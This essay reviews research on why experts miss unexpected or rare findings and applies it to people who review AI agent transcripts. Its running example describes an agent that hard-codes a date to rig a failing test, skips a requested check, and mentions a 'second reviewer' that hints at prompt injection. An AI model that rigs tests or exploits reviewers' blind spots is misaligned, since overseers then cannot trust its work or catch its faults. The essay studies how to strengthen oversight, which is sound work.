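Missing a gorilla in a lung scan has no clinical consequence, because a real scan would never contain one. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists would miss abnormalities that do occur in patients. Fifty radiologists were asked to mark the lung nodules in seven chest CT scans. The final scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues suggest that the mass was harder to notice because it lay outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were searching for nodules inside it.

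Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted which radiologists would miss the mass. Williams and colleagues had no novice group, so they could not compare radiologists with untrained people. But if expertise protected against such misses, the most experienced or most accurate radiologists would probably have done somewhat better.

In a follow-up experiment, only one of 30 participants missed the mass, but this time the researchers had given them a list of possible findings that included "breast mass." The result shows that the mass was easy to see, but not how well radiologists do when they haven't been told what to look for.

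Hults and colleagues point out that even the first experiment may not have measured pure inattentional blindness. Breast masses and swollen nodes turn up on chest scans, so the radiologists may have been partly watching for them. That is a fair objection to the label, but it makes the result more worrying for patients, because two thirds of the radiologists missed a large tumour of a kind they had some reason to expect.

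### Experts compared with novices

Studies that compare experts directly with novices have had mixed results, though experts did better in the following two. Memmert showed the gorilla video to 24 basketball players with around 12 years of experience and 24 people without that experience. Fifteen of the players noticed the gorilla, compared with eight of the others. In another experiment, police officers and trainees carried out a simulated traffic stop in which a pistol was on the car's dashboard. A third of the experienced officers failed to notice it, compared with 58% of the trainees.

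Hults and colleagues describe a study in which anaesthetists did worse than students at noticing abnormalities in a video of a simulated operation. The 31 anaesthetists and 46 senior medical students were asked to report abnormalities of every kind. When the patient's head moved, 83% of the students noticed, compared with only 42% of the anaesthetists. More students also noticed a leaking catheter. Because participants were told to look for abnormalities, this was not a strict test of inattentional blindness, but the task was close to what an overseer does.

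The most carefully designed study in which experts did worse used fingerprints. Psychologists in Australia recruited 40 analysts from forensic agencies, with ten years of experience on average, and 40 novices. Everyone compared six pairs of prints while thinking aloud and decided whether each pair matched. The last pair contained an image of a gorilla. Half the participants saw a gorilla one centimetre tall near the edge of a print, in a smudged or unremarkable area. The other half saw a silhouette that filled almost the entire print, blended in to look like thicker ridges. The psychologists had adjusted both images until about half of a pilot group noticed them.

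Similar numbers of analysts and novices noticed the small gorilla (six of 20 and four of 20), but only two of 20 analysts noticed the large one, against nine of 20 novices (p = .022). The analysts worked carefully. They spent an average of 108 seconds on the pair with the gorilla, about twice as long as the novices. Across the experiment, they judged 93% of pairs correctly, against 69% for the novices, and never declared a match between prints from different fingers.

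The psychologists think the analysts missed the large gorilla because of their skill. A finger pressed harder leaves thicker ridges, so ridge thickness is little help in identifying whose finger it was, and analysts learn to ignore it. The psychologists therefore see missing the gorilla as a by-product of ignoring irrelevant detail efficiently, and no reason to doubt the analysts' work.

The analysts were on average 21 years older than the novices, which may explain the difference, because other research suggests that inattentional blindness increases with age. The analysts may also have been more embarrassed to mention a gorilla, although the psychologists asked up to three follow-up questions, the last of which named it. The difference is no longer statistically significant if only people who mentioned the gorilla while comparing the prints count as having noticed it. But age and embarrassment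 should have affected the results for both gorillas, and the analysts did worse only on the large one.

*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) collected the earlier comparisons, including the studies of radiologists, basketball players, police officers and anaesthetists. The table lists some of these and adds the fingerprint results.

| More expert group | Unexpected thing | Experts who noticed | Less expert people who noticed |
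|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | gorilla in a lung scan | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Basketball players | gorilla in a ball game | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Police officers | gun on a dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Paramedics with driver training | child running near a road | 28 of 29 (97%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Paramedics with driver training | rubbish bin near a road | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
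| Soldiers who monitor security cameras | woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 17 of 43 (40%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Anaesthetists | patient's head moving | 13 of 31 (42%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Fingerprint analysts | small gorilla in a smudged area | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Fingerprint analysts | large gorilla made of thick ridges | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Ekelund and colleagues combined 14 samples totalling 1,153 people. Sixty-two per cent of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected thing. The weighted odds ratio was 1.33, meaning the odds of noticing (the number who notice divided by the number who do not) were a third higher for experts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with a moderate advantage, no advantage, or a slight disadvantage. One correction for unpublished results reduced the ratio to 1.06.

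The average also hides a lot of variation. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that the true odds ratio in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76. Expertise might therefore help or hinder a great deal in some situations, even though its average effect is very small.

A much larger study than any of these, an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, also found little effect of experience. Each participant assessed five surgical cases, and the chest X-ray in the last case had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Hults and colleagues report that 4.2% of the anaesthetists and 7.2% of the trainees mentioned it. Only 34 people noticed the gorilla, so neither percentage is precise, but a strong protective effect of experience would probably have shown up.

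### Does skill leave attention to spare?

One argument for trusting experts to notice the unexpected has three premises: practice makes a task easier, an easier task leaves more attention for everything else, and people with attention to spare are more likely to notice the unexpected. The evidence for these premises is uneven.

People notice more when their main task is less demanding. In an example from Hults and colleagues, surgeons watched a video of an operation. Of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments, only three noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. But about 90% of both groups saw a stitch in the middle of the picture.

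The argument also depends on expertise making the task less demanding. Ekelund and colleagues think it fails on this point, because people can be better at a task and still find it hard. Drew's radiologists found far more nodules than the novices did but still missed 45% of them, so they were probably working hard. Other research has found that people who are better at the main task are no more likely to notice the unexpected object, which fits this explanation.

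There is also an unstated premise that experts leave their spare attention unused. They could instead use it to do the main task more thoroughly. The fingerprint analysts may have done this, since they took twice as long as novices on the same prints. Similarly, a skilled programmer reading a transcript could use the time saved on easy lines to examine the query more closely, and be no more likely to notice a strange remark about file names.

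Memmert's basketball players support the argument best, because counting passes should be easy for someone who has played for 12 years and a gorilla has no special meaning in basketball. The police officers are weaker support, because although they may have had more attention to spare, they may also just have learned to look for guns.

### Does skill teach people what to ignore?

The opposite argument is that expertise makes the attentional set more selective. Experts have learned which details are informative and concentrate on those, so they are more likely to miss anything that resembles an uninformative detail.

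Eye-tracking research supports the claim that experts concentrate on what matters. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) combined studies of how people look at images, diagrams and other visual material, whose participants included 819 experts and 893 novices. Experts looked at the areas relevant to the task more often than novices did. The experiments with grey shapes support the next step in the argument, that people are less likely to notice things that resemble what they are ignoring.

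A sharper attentional set can make experts better at noticing some unexpected things and worse at noticing others, depending on what those things look like. The large gorilla resembled heavy finger pressure, which analysts, unlike novices, know to ignore. The paramedics, who were judging whether road scenes were safe, showed the same pattern. Nearly all of them noticed the running child, but none noticed the rubbish bin, which posed little danger.

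Some results fit less well. Analysts noticed the small gorilla slightly more often than novices did, even though it was in the kind of smudged area that analysts consider useless. The psychologists suggest that both groups may have ignored those areas. In Drew's experiment, the gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so anyone searching for nodules would have tended to filter it out. The novices were searching for nodules too, so that filter came from the instructions, not from years of practice.

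Ekelund and colleagues also tested whether experts do better when the unexpected object is relevant to their field, and found no sign that they do. The odds ratio was 1.13 in the nine samples with a relevant object and 2.10 in the five with an irrelevant one. This is the opposite of the predicted pattern, but they warn against reading much into so few studies.

This counts against a simple version of the sharpening argument, but something can be relevant to a person's field without being relevant to what that person is looking for at the moment. A patient's moving head matters to an anaesthetist, but one who is watching the heart rate and blood pressure may not have it in mind, and the study had given participants a list of normal values for such measurements. This explanation comes after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to classify the objects by their relevance to the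 search before seeing who noticed them.

On balance, neither argument supports a general rule about experts. The sharpening argument has better-supported premises, and it can explain why experts do better in some studies and worse in others. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any result unless researchers specify the attentional set in advance.

The psychologists' reassurance about fingerprint analysts may also not apply to people who check AI transcripts. Analysts can safely ignore ridge thickness because the physics of a finger on a surface does not change, and they have had a century to learn what varies for harmless reasons. But overseers judge what is harmless from their experience with earlier AI systems. Remarks about file names may have been noise in every transcript an overseer has read and still be the only sign of trouble in a newer model's run.

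### How a question can hide the answer

A question can also create an attentional set. A 49-year-old man with a dark spot on the white of his left eye was referred to a specialist eye hospital to rule out melanoma, a cancer. A scan showed that the spot was a piece of metal that had flown into the eye ten years earlier. Twelve ophthalmologists then examined him for a few minutes each at one of the hospital's teaching meetings. They agreed that the spot was not a melanoma and that the metal could stay where it was.

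One of them then remarked that the man's left iris was darker than the right. Iron leaching from a metal fragment can stain the iris brown, and by then it is poisoning the eye and may eventually blind it. The group reversed its advice and recommended urgent surgery to remove the fragment. Hults and colleagues count 11 of the 12 ophthalmologists as having missed the signs of iron toxicity. The patient had noticed the colour change but thought it did not matter.

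This is a single case, and nobody examined the man with a different question in mind, so it cannot prove that the wording caused the oversight. The doctors had the knowledge they needed, since they recognised what the colour meant as soon as somebody mentioned it. They had also correctly answered the question they were asked, which may have made the examination feel finished.

A study of brain scans comes closer to a controlled comparison. Hults and colleagues report that neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The instruction helped because it specified the right target, unlike the one given to the ophthalmologists.

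Sport offers a similar case, because coaches tell players what to watch. In *The dark side of visual awareness in sport* (Furley and Memmert, 2010), participants watched a basketball scene while concentrating on one defender, then chose what to do with the ball. An unguarded teammate, the best person to pass to, stood close to that defender. Four of 13 competitive players missed the teammate, compared with seven of 12 students who had taken only a basic class. The players did better, but nearly a third of them still missed the best pass.

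### From pictures to text

All these experiments used pictures, videos or live scenes. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) used written material, which makes it the closest to an overseer's work. The researchers gave 90 doctors four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities and choose the next step in treatment. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 46 of the doctors, it stated that the patient's pupils were "equal, round, and reactive to light", a normal finding from an eye examination, which a body scan cannot show. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink.

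Seventy-five per cent of the doctors flagged the television quotation, but 21.7% flagged the sentence about pupils. Among senior doctors, 60.7% flagged the odd sentence in their report, compared with 43.3% of those still in training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .13). The doctors did not have to report anything strange they saw, so some may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. Because the instructions asked about abnormalities, the experiment also does not meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness.

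The gap between the two sentences is large enough to hold up despite those problems, and it is bad news for overseers because the second reviewer at step 9 is much more like the sentence about the pupils than the television quotation. Software projects often have second reviewers, and they do ask for short file names, so the remark is odd only in light of the rest of the transcript.

Domain knowledge can both help and hinder here. A reader with no medical training would not know that a body scan cannot show how pupils react, and so would see no anomaly in the sentence. Doctors know enough to see what is wrong, but the sentence sounds so familiar to them that they may not stop to apply that knowledge.

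Noticing an anomaly also doesn't ensure that people act on it. Of the 43 doctors who spotted the intruding sentence, only one mentioned contacting the radiology department about it, and one drew a smiley face in the margin. An overseer might likewise find the second reviewer amusing and read on.

Reading a transcript differs from scrolling through a scan in several other ways that probably affect what people miss. No experiment has measured these effects side by side, so the last column is a prediction.

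| | Scrolling through a scan | Reading a transcript | Likely effect in a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a thing odd | its shape or brightness | its meaning; every line looks much the same | nothing stands out until the reader has understood the line |
| Where the eyes must go | a large object may catch the corner of the eye | the reader has to look at the words themselves | skimming hides more |
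| What the reader must remember | little, since a gorilla is out of place in any lung | what the rest of the run contained | longer runs hide more |
| How long the thing is visible | a few slices, sometimes faintly | as long as the reader stays on the page | careful readers miss less |
| Checking a suspicion | scroll back and look | search the text for a word | easier, but only once the reader is suspicious |

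Twelve of the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and failed to recognise it, whereas an overseer who skips step 9 never sees what it contains. To tell these two failures apart, researchers need eye tracking, or at least a record of which passages were on the screen and for how long.

### An overseer with one misbehaviour to find

If a company tells an overseer to check the sales-report transcript for rigged tests, the overseer will probably find the hard-coded date at step 8, much as nearly everyone found the breast mass once it was on a list. The instruction probably won't help the second reviewer, and it could make the remark harder to notice.

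Daniel Simons, one of the creators of the original gorilla video, later made a new one that contained a gorilla and other unexpected events. According to the Illinois News Bureau, everyone who already knew about the gorilla spotted it, but only 17% of them noticed any of the other events, compared with 29% of people who had never heard of the original video. The gap may be due to chance. Even so, knowing about the gorilla did not make people better at noticing the other events. A company that warns its reviewers about a recent incident might hope that the warning will also help them notice other problems.

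Telling overseers which fault to look for may not even guarantee that they find it. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) studied searches in which the target stays the same but the difficulty of the search changes without warning. As their title indicates, people can then miss a conspicuous target they are looking for. An overseer told to look for rigged tests, and used to finding them in test files, might miss one that works through a settings file, even though the instruction covers both.

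Whether an experienced programmer would do worse than a beginner at step 9 depends on what the programmer has learned to ignore. Agents write a lot of routine text about file names and folders, and a programmer may read past it as a fingerprint analyst sees past thick ridges. A beginner reading every line might stop and wonder who the second reviewer is. But an overseer whose experience includes prompt injection, in which outside text carries hidden instructions to an agent, might react to the phrase as the police officers did to the gun.

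Telling the overseer to "look for anything unusual" is also unreliable, since the anaesthetists and the doctors reading reports had roughly that instruction and still missed most of what was planted. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports that radiologists train to detect common unexpected findings rather than depend on stumbling across them, and that they may have search strategies for problems outside the main question. This partly solves the problem by making more things expected. An overseer could do the same with a list of things to check for, including instructions from people who do not appear in the run. Such a list covers only what its writers have thought of, and it becomes less useful as it grows because each extra item takes time from the others.

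Overseers could also do without the narrow instruction, at least for a first reading. Some radiologists and pathologists look at the images before they read the referring doctor's question, so that they have to examine everything. An overseer could likewise read a transcript once before learning which misbehaviour the company is worried about. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) found similar omissions in models with narrow instructions, so switching to an AI reader would not by itself avoid the problem. None of this would help much with the missing comparison of sales totals, because there is nothing to look at when something is absent. Radiologists have overlooked a missing collarbone for the same reason.

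Testing real overseers for inattentional blindness would take many people, because each reader can be surprised only once. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect as small as their average would take more than 500 experts and 500 novices. A difference as large as the one for the big fingerprint gorilla would need only about 25 people in each group. Researchers could look for effects of that size by giving some readers a transcript with a single oddity and others a transcript with none, to measure how often people report an oddity that isn't there. They should then ask increasingly specific questions, ending with where in the transcript the oddity was, because some readers who say they noticed nothing will be able to point to it.

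## Missing the second fault after finding the first

A reader who catches the hard-coded date at step 8 of the sales-report transcript still has two anomalies to find, and catching the date may make that harder. Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that after finding one abnormality in an image they were more likely to miss another. They called this satisfaction of search, and psychologists now usually call it a subsequent search miss. To show that finding the first target causes the miss, researchers have to show that people find the second target more often when it is alone.

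Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that missing a second abnormality after finding the first can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

### Why the name changed

The old name for this error, "satisfaction of search", assumes a cause. In 1962 W. J. Tuddenham suggested that radiologists who find an abnormality become satisfied that they understand the image and stop looking too soon. Nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years.

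Kevin Berbaum and colleagues then took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to copies of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there. But in an experiment published in 1991, they spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In 1998 the same group tracked radiologists' eyes and found that the radiologists looked at the real abnormality for as long with the nodule as without it. Because of such results, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejects the idea that people stop searching early.

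In 2010 Fleck, Samei and Mitroff found the same effect in young adults with no medical training who were searching for the letter T among Ls, so the cause could not be peculiar to X-rays or radiologists. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff proposed the new name in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (2013). The name describes the error but not its cause, for which there are now three main explanations.

### Stopping early

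If Tuddenham was right, people should search for less time after finding one fault, and those who stop soonest should miss the most. Early tests gave mixed results. In one, radiologists spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities, but they had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of the images. In a laboratory study by Cain, Adamo and Mitroff, people rarely stopped immediately after finding the first target.

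Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that the total time Berbaum measured in 1991 includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the first abnormality. The total can therefore stay the same even if the search for others gets shorter. Berbaum's group later found a similar pattern with CT scans. The readers, mostly trainees, spent nine seconds more on slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices.

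Hollingworth and colleagues measured search time separately. They asked 60 people with no radiology training to look for "ghosts", semi-transparent faces blended into pictures of forests. Some pictures had one obvious face and one faint one. Other versions of these pictures had only one of the two faces, and each person saw only one version of each. People found 58.3% of the faint faces that were alone, but 48.1% of those that shared a picture with an obvious face.

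They also gave up sooner after a find. People who missed a faint face that was alone had searched for 16.5 seconds on average. When they found the obvious face but missed the faint one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they took to report the obvious face. Some people kept searching for only two seconds after a find and others for 21. Among those who searched longer, the first find tended to reduce detection of the faint face less (a correlation of −0.32). This modest correlation does not prove that the hasty searchers would have done better if made to continue.

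Part of the gap between 58.3% and 48.1% could be larger or smaller depending on how researchers calculate it. All three explanations are about what happens after the first find, so researchers often look only at trials where people found the obvious target first. This exaggerates the effect, because it discards the trials where the faint target was easy enough to find first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out a correction. Let p be the chance of finding the faint target when the obvious one has no influence, and let q be the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first. Among trials where people found the obvious target first, or found nothing else, the expected share in which they also found the faint one is:

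pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The numerator covers trials where people found both targets in that order, and 1 − p covers trials where they missed the faint one. For the forest experiment, the formula gives an expected rate of 55.4%, and the actual rate was 46.2%. The effect therefore survived the correction in that experiment, but it did not survive in two of Becker and colleagues' own data sets.

Hollingworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 radiologists at a conference. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those near an obvious face. Their detection rate fell more than the untrained group's, but 18 people are too few to conclude that radiologists are more prone to this kind of miss. The radiologists were also under more time pressure. Both groups had an average of 30 seconds per picture, but the radiologists used 27 seconds and the untrained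 group used 19.

### Looking for more of the same

Finding a target could also change what people look for. A radiologist who has just found a fracture might keep looking for fractures and overlook a tumour. This explanation, known as perceptual set, predicts that people will miss a second target more often if it differs from the first.

Biggs and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage screening, using nearly 100 kinds of forbidden object. People missed fewer second objects when these shared the first one's colour or category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the two objects were identical. But finding the first object still made people miss some identical second ones, so perceptual set cannot be the only cause.

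Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, compared 34 people who had experience with breast images, including trainees, with 42 students who had none. Both groups searched computer-generated mammograms for two kinds of lesion, masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Each image with two lesions had two matching images, each with one of the lesions removed. On average, people found 52.2% of lesions that were alone but only 29.6% of second lesions. The drop was practically the same in both groups.

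Experience changed which second lesions people missed. The students found 36.7% of second lesions that matched the first and 18.9% of those that did not, while the experienced readers found about 29% of each. Adamo and colleagues think this is because experienced readers know that masses and calcifications can occur together, so they switch more quickly between looking for one and the other.

Experience may still reduce the overall loss in some cases. The experienced readers were faster than the students but no better at finding single lesions, so they had little chance to use their skill on these images. All the masses were the same size and shape, and so were all the calcifications, and the students learned what to look for in a few practice trials. Real lesions vary much more. However, *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning* (Park, Branch and Hegdé, 2022) notes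 that other studies have found the effect even in highly trained people.

### Attention and memory used up by the first find

The third explanation, resource depletion, is that people are still occupied with the first target when they reach the second. They might be working out what the first one means or remembering where it was. If this explanation is right, they should sometimes look at the second target and fail to recognise it, and they should do better once they no longer have to keep the first in mind.

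Cain and Mitroff tested the second prediction by removing the first target from the screen as soon as people found it. People then missed fewer second targets. In a later experiment, the researchers ended each search when people found the first target, then showed the same display a little later without that target. People found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start.

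Attention also seems to be briefly unavailable after a find. In an "attentional blink", people miss something that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after a target they have detected. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* reports the same pattern in searches where people move their own eyes around a display. People were more likely to miss the second target if they looked at it within that interval after finding the first. Crowded surroundings also made a second target harder to find, but made no difference when there was only one target.

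Eye tracking suggests that looking at a target and still missing it is more common in radiology than in simple laboratory searches. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In searches for Ts among Ls, people had looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, which may be why they usually look in the right place.

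In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues try to combine the three explanations. They propose that the first target becomes an "attentional template", a description in working memory of what to look for. The template would use up memory and favour similar targets. It would also fade with time, which would explain why people who search for longer find more. The theory is largely untested. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, both groups found matching second lesions faster, as the theory predicts, but the experienced readers did not find more of them.

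### How this differs from inattentional blindness

*How did I miss that?* points out that in a subsequent search miss, unlike in inattentional blindness, people overlook something they are looking for. The two can still be hard to tell apart. The gorilla in the lung scan was close to a nodule, so finding that nodule might be why most of the radiologists missed the gorilla.

Finding the nodule near the gorilla is unlikely to be why radiologists in that experiment missed the gorilla. If finding it had made them stop looking, the seven of 24 who missed the nodule should have been the most likely to see the gorilla. None of them did, and the four radiologists who saw the gorilla had all found the nodule.

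This is only weak evidence, because so few people saw the gorilla. If finding the nodule and seeing the gorilla were unrelated, all four who saw the gorilla would still be among the 17 who found the nodule about 22% of the time. The scan also contained other nodules, and finding those may have affected the seven who missed this one. But there is no sign that finding the nearby nodule made radiologists more likely to miss the gorilla. Perhaps those who searched that part of the lung most carefully were more likely to see both.

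### Code reviewers who see someone else's comment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of subsequent search misses in AI transcripts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) covers people and models checking AI reasoning that contains planted errors. The researchers asked the models whether an error was present and, if so, its type. Their answers cannot show whether finding one error makes a checker more likely to miss another.

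The closest evidence from text is about code review. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to each review one of two pieces of Java code. Each piece contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. Some developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type, and the others saw no comment.

In the first piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value passed in from elsewhere in the program, a fault reviewers seldom look for. In the second, it was about a corner case, an unusual input that makes the code give the wrong answer.

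| Subject of the comment | Found the other bug of that type, with comment | Same, without comment | Found the bug of a different type, with comment | Same, without comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the empty value raised the odds of finding the other bug of that type about twelvefold. The comment about a corner case made no clear difference, probably because reviewers look for corner cases anyway. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from other types of bug.

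The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence that there is no harm. Across both pieces of code, 63% of the developers who saw a comment (27 of 43) found the bug of a different type, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment (30 of 42). That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few developers, the experiment could also have missed a real loss as large as the one in the forest pictures.

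Reading someone else's comment is also different from finding a bug yourself. Spadini and colleagues did check whether developers who found one bug were less likely to find a second, and saw no significant effect. But careful developers tend to find more bugs of every kind, which could hide any harm caused by finding the first one. The forest and mammogram experiments avoided this problem by comparing how often the same people found targets with and without another target present.

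### After the reader finds the hard-coded date

The three explanations predict different things about a reader who has just found the hard-coded date at step 8. The remaining anomalies are the mention of a "second reviewer" at step 9 and the missing comparison between the old and new sales figures.

A reader who stops at step 8 misses both the second reviewer in step 9 and the agent's failure to compare the figures. If they read a few more lines, they may notice the reviewer, but they have to read to the end to know that the agent never compared the figures. Stopping early is sensible if the reader only has to decide whether the run was faulty, but it is a mistake if the faults need different responses. A developer can repair the rigged test in minutes, whereas the second reviewer might be a sign that someone has slipped instructions to the agent.

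If the reader looks for more of the same, what they find depends on how they describe the first fault. A reader who thinks "hard-coded value" may search for other values typed in by hand, which will not uncover either remaining anomaly. A reader who thinks "the tests can't be trusted" may wonder how else the agent checked its work and discover that it never compared the figures. Neither description would lead the reader to the second reviewer. Experience might help a programmer who has learned that agents which rig one test often leave other things unchecked, much as the radiologists knew that masses and calcifications can occur together.

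If attention is the problem, the reader may miss the remark about file names in step 9 because they are still thinking about the rigged test in step 8. An attentional blink is over in half a second, but working out what a rigged test implies could take much longer. Noticing the missing comparison depends on memory, because the reader has to recall the original request not to change the figures. They may have lost track of it while investigating step 8, and could recover it by writing down the fault and rereading the request.

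All of this assumes that finding the hard-coded date affects whether the reader notices the remark about a second reviewer. The reader was not looking for a second reviewer and might have missed the remark even in a transcript with no other faults.

### An experiment with matched transcripts

To test whether finding a rigged test causes readers to miss a second fault, researchers could make two versions of each transcript, one in which the agent rigs the failing test and one in which it repairs the script properly in about the same number of words. Everything else would be identical, including the second fault. If readers miss that fault equally often in both versions, the rigged test is not the cause.

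The second fault could be another rigged test, a different kind of fault that readers know to look for, or a missing step. Each reader could check many transcripts with these faults. A truly unexpected oddity would need a separate group of readers. The researchers would record how long readers spend on the rest of the transcript after flagging a fault. For some readers, the software would also hide each passage once they flagged it, as Cain and Mitroff did with their targets.

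| Explanation | Reading time after the first flag | Second fault that readers miss most | Effect of hiding the flagged passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | shorter than in the version without the first fault | whichever comes latest | little |
| Looking for more of the same | about the same | one unlike the first | little, if readers still have that type of fault in mind |
| Attention or memory used up | about the same | one that comes soon after the first or depends on remembering an earlier step | readers find more second faults |

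The order of the faults needs to vary too. In *First Come First Served* (2022), code reviewers were less likely to find one of two planted defects when its file came last. Readers might miss a late fault simply because it comes late. All readers should also get the same instructions about how many faults to expect. In *Great expectations*, two groups with different expectations found both targets about equally often (56% and 53%), but the measured size of the subsequent search miss effect still differed.

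The researchers should also count false alarms. In some radiology studies, readers found fewer of the other abnormalities when an image contained an extra one, but raised just as many false alarms. In others, both numbers fell, which means readers had become more reluctant to report anything. If overseers become more reluctant too, asking them to flag weaker suspicions after the first fault might recover some of what they miss, but with more false alarms.

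## Rare faults and growing trust

An experiment with matched transcripts would give readers plenty of faults to find, but an overseer at work may read hundreds of sound transcripts before meeting a serious fault. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A long run of sound transcripts can also make an overseer trust the AI more and check it less, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

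### Rare targets and the professionals who look for them

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, and varied how often a tool appeared. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that later experiments with untrained people have found miss rates of 40% or more when targets appeared 10% of the time or less.

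In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity causes radiologists to miss cancers. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The session differed from the clinic in other ways, including that no patient's care depended on it, but both used the same images and skilled readers, so rarity probably explains most of the gap.

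The evidence on other professions is less complete. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained airport screeners among those who show the effect. Screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets in the field, but without a matching test at high prevalence, nobody knows how much of that is due to rarity. People who examine blood cells under a microscope also show the effect, at least when they get feedback. When Lyu and colleagues told experts and novices after every answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous once cancerous cells were rare. Without that feedback, neither group changed much.

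Experience does not seem to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Most of the studies tested novices, so a modest benefit of experience could have gone undetected.

### What rarity does to the reader

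Rarity mainly changes a reader's criterion and has little effect on sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues compared searches in which 1–30% of cases contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The criterion figure may be too high, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But even a much smaller shift would be consistent with readers of rare faults still seeing the evidence but needing more of it before they report a fault.

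The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after each case whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some related tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category as it becomes rarer, including things they would earlier have left out. An overseer who has read sound transcripts for months might similarly begin to flag trivial oddities.

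Overseers get little feedback, and they learn more about their false alarms than about their misses. Somebody usually investigates a flagged transcript, but a missed fault may never come to light. This imbalance would probably raise an overseer's criterion for flagging, though no experiment has tested that on transcripts.

The criterion is only part of what changes. One leading model of search has two thresholds, one for deciding that an item is a target and another for giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer. Stopping early may do little harm in a picture that takes a few seconds to search, but a reader who gives up at step 100 of a 300-step transcript has no evidence about the other 200 steps and would miss any fault there, however ready they were to flag one.

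Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, objected to the early experiments because people who seldom find anything start answering very quickly, and many of their misses are slips that they notice at once and would correct if allowed. This is a good reason to doubt some laboratory figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the mammogram results, because radiologists don't write reports by reflex. The objection may apply well to overseers who click "approve" dozens of times an hour.

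A particular kind of fault can also be rare even when faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about baggage screening in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an overseer who finds a rigged test every day could still be poor at spotting a fault that might turn up once a year, such as text that an outsider has slipped into a run.

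### Ten faulty transcripts in 10,000

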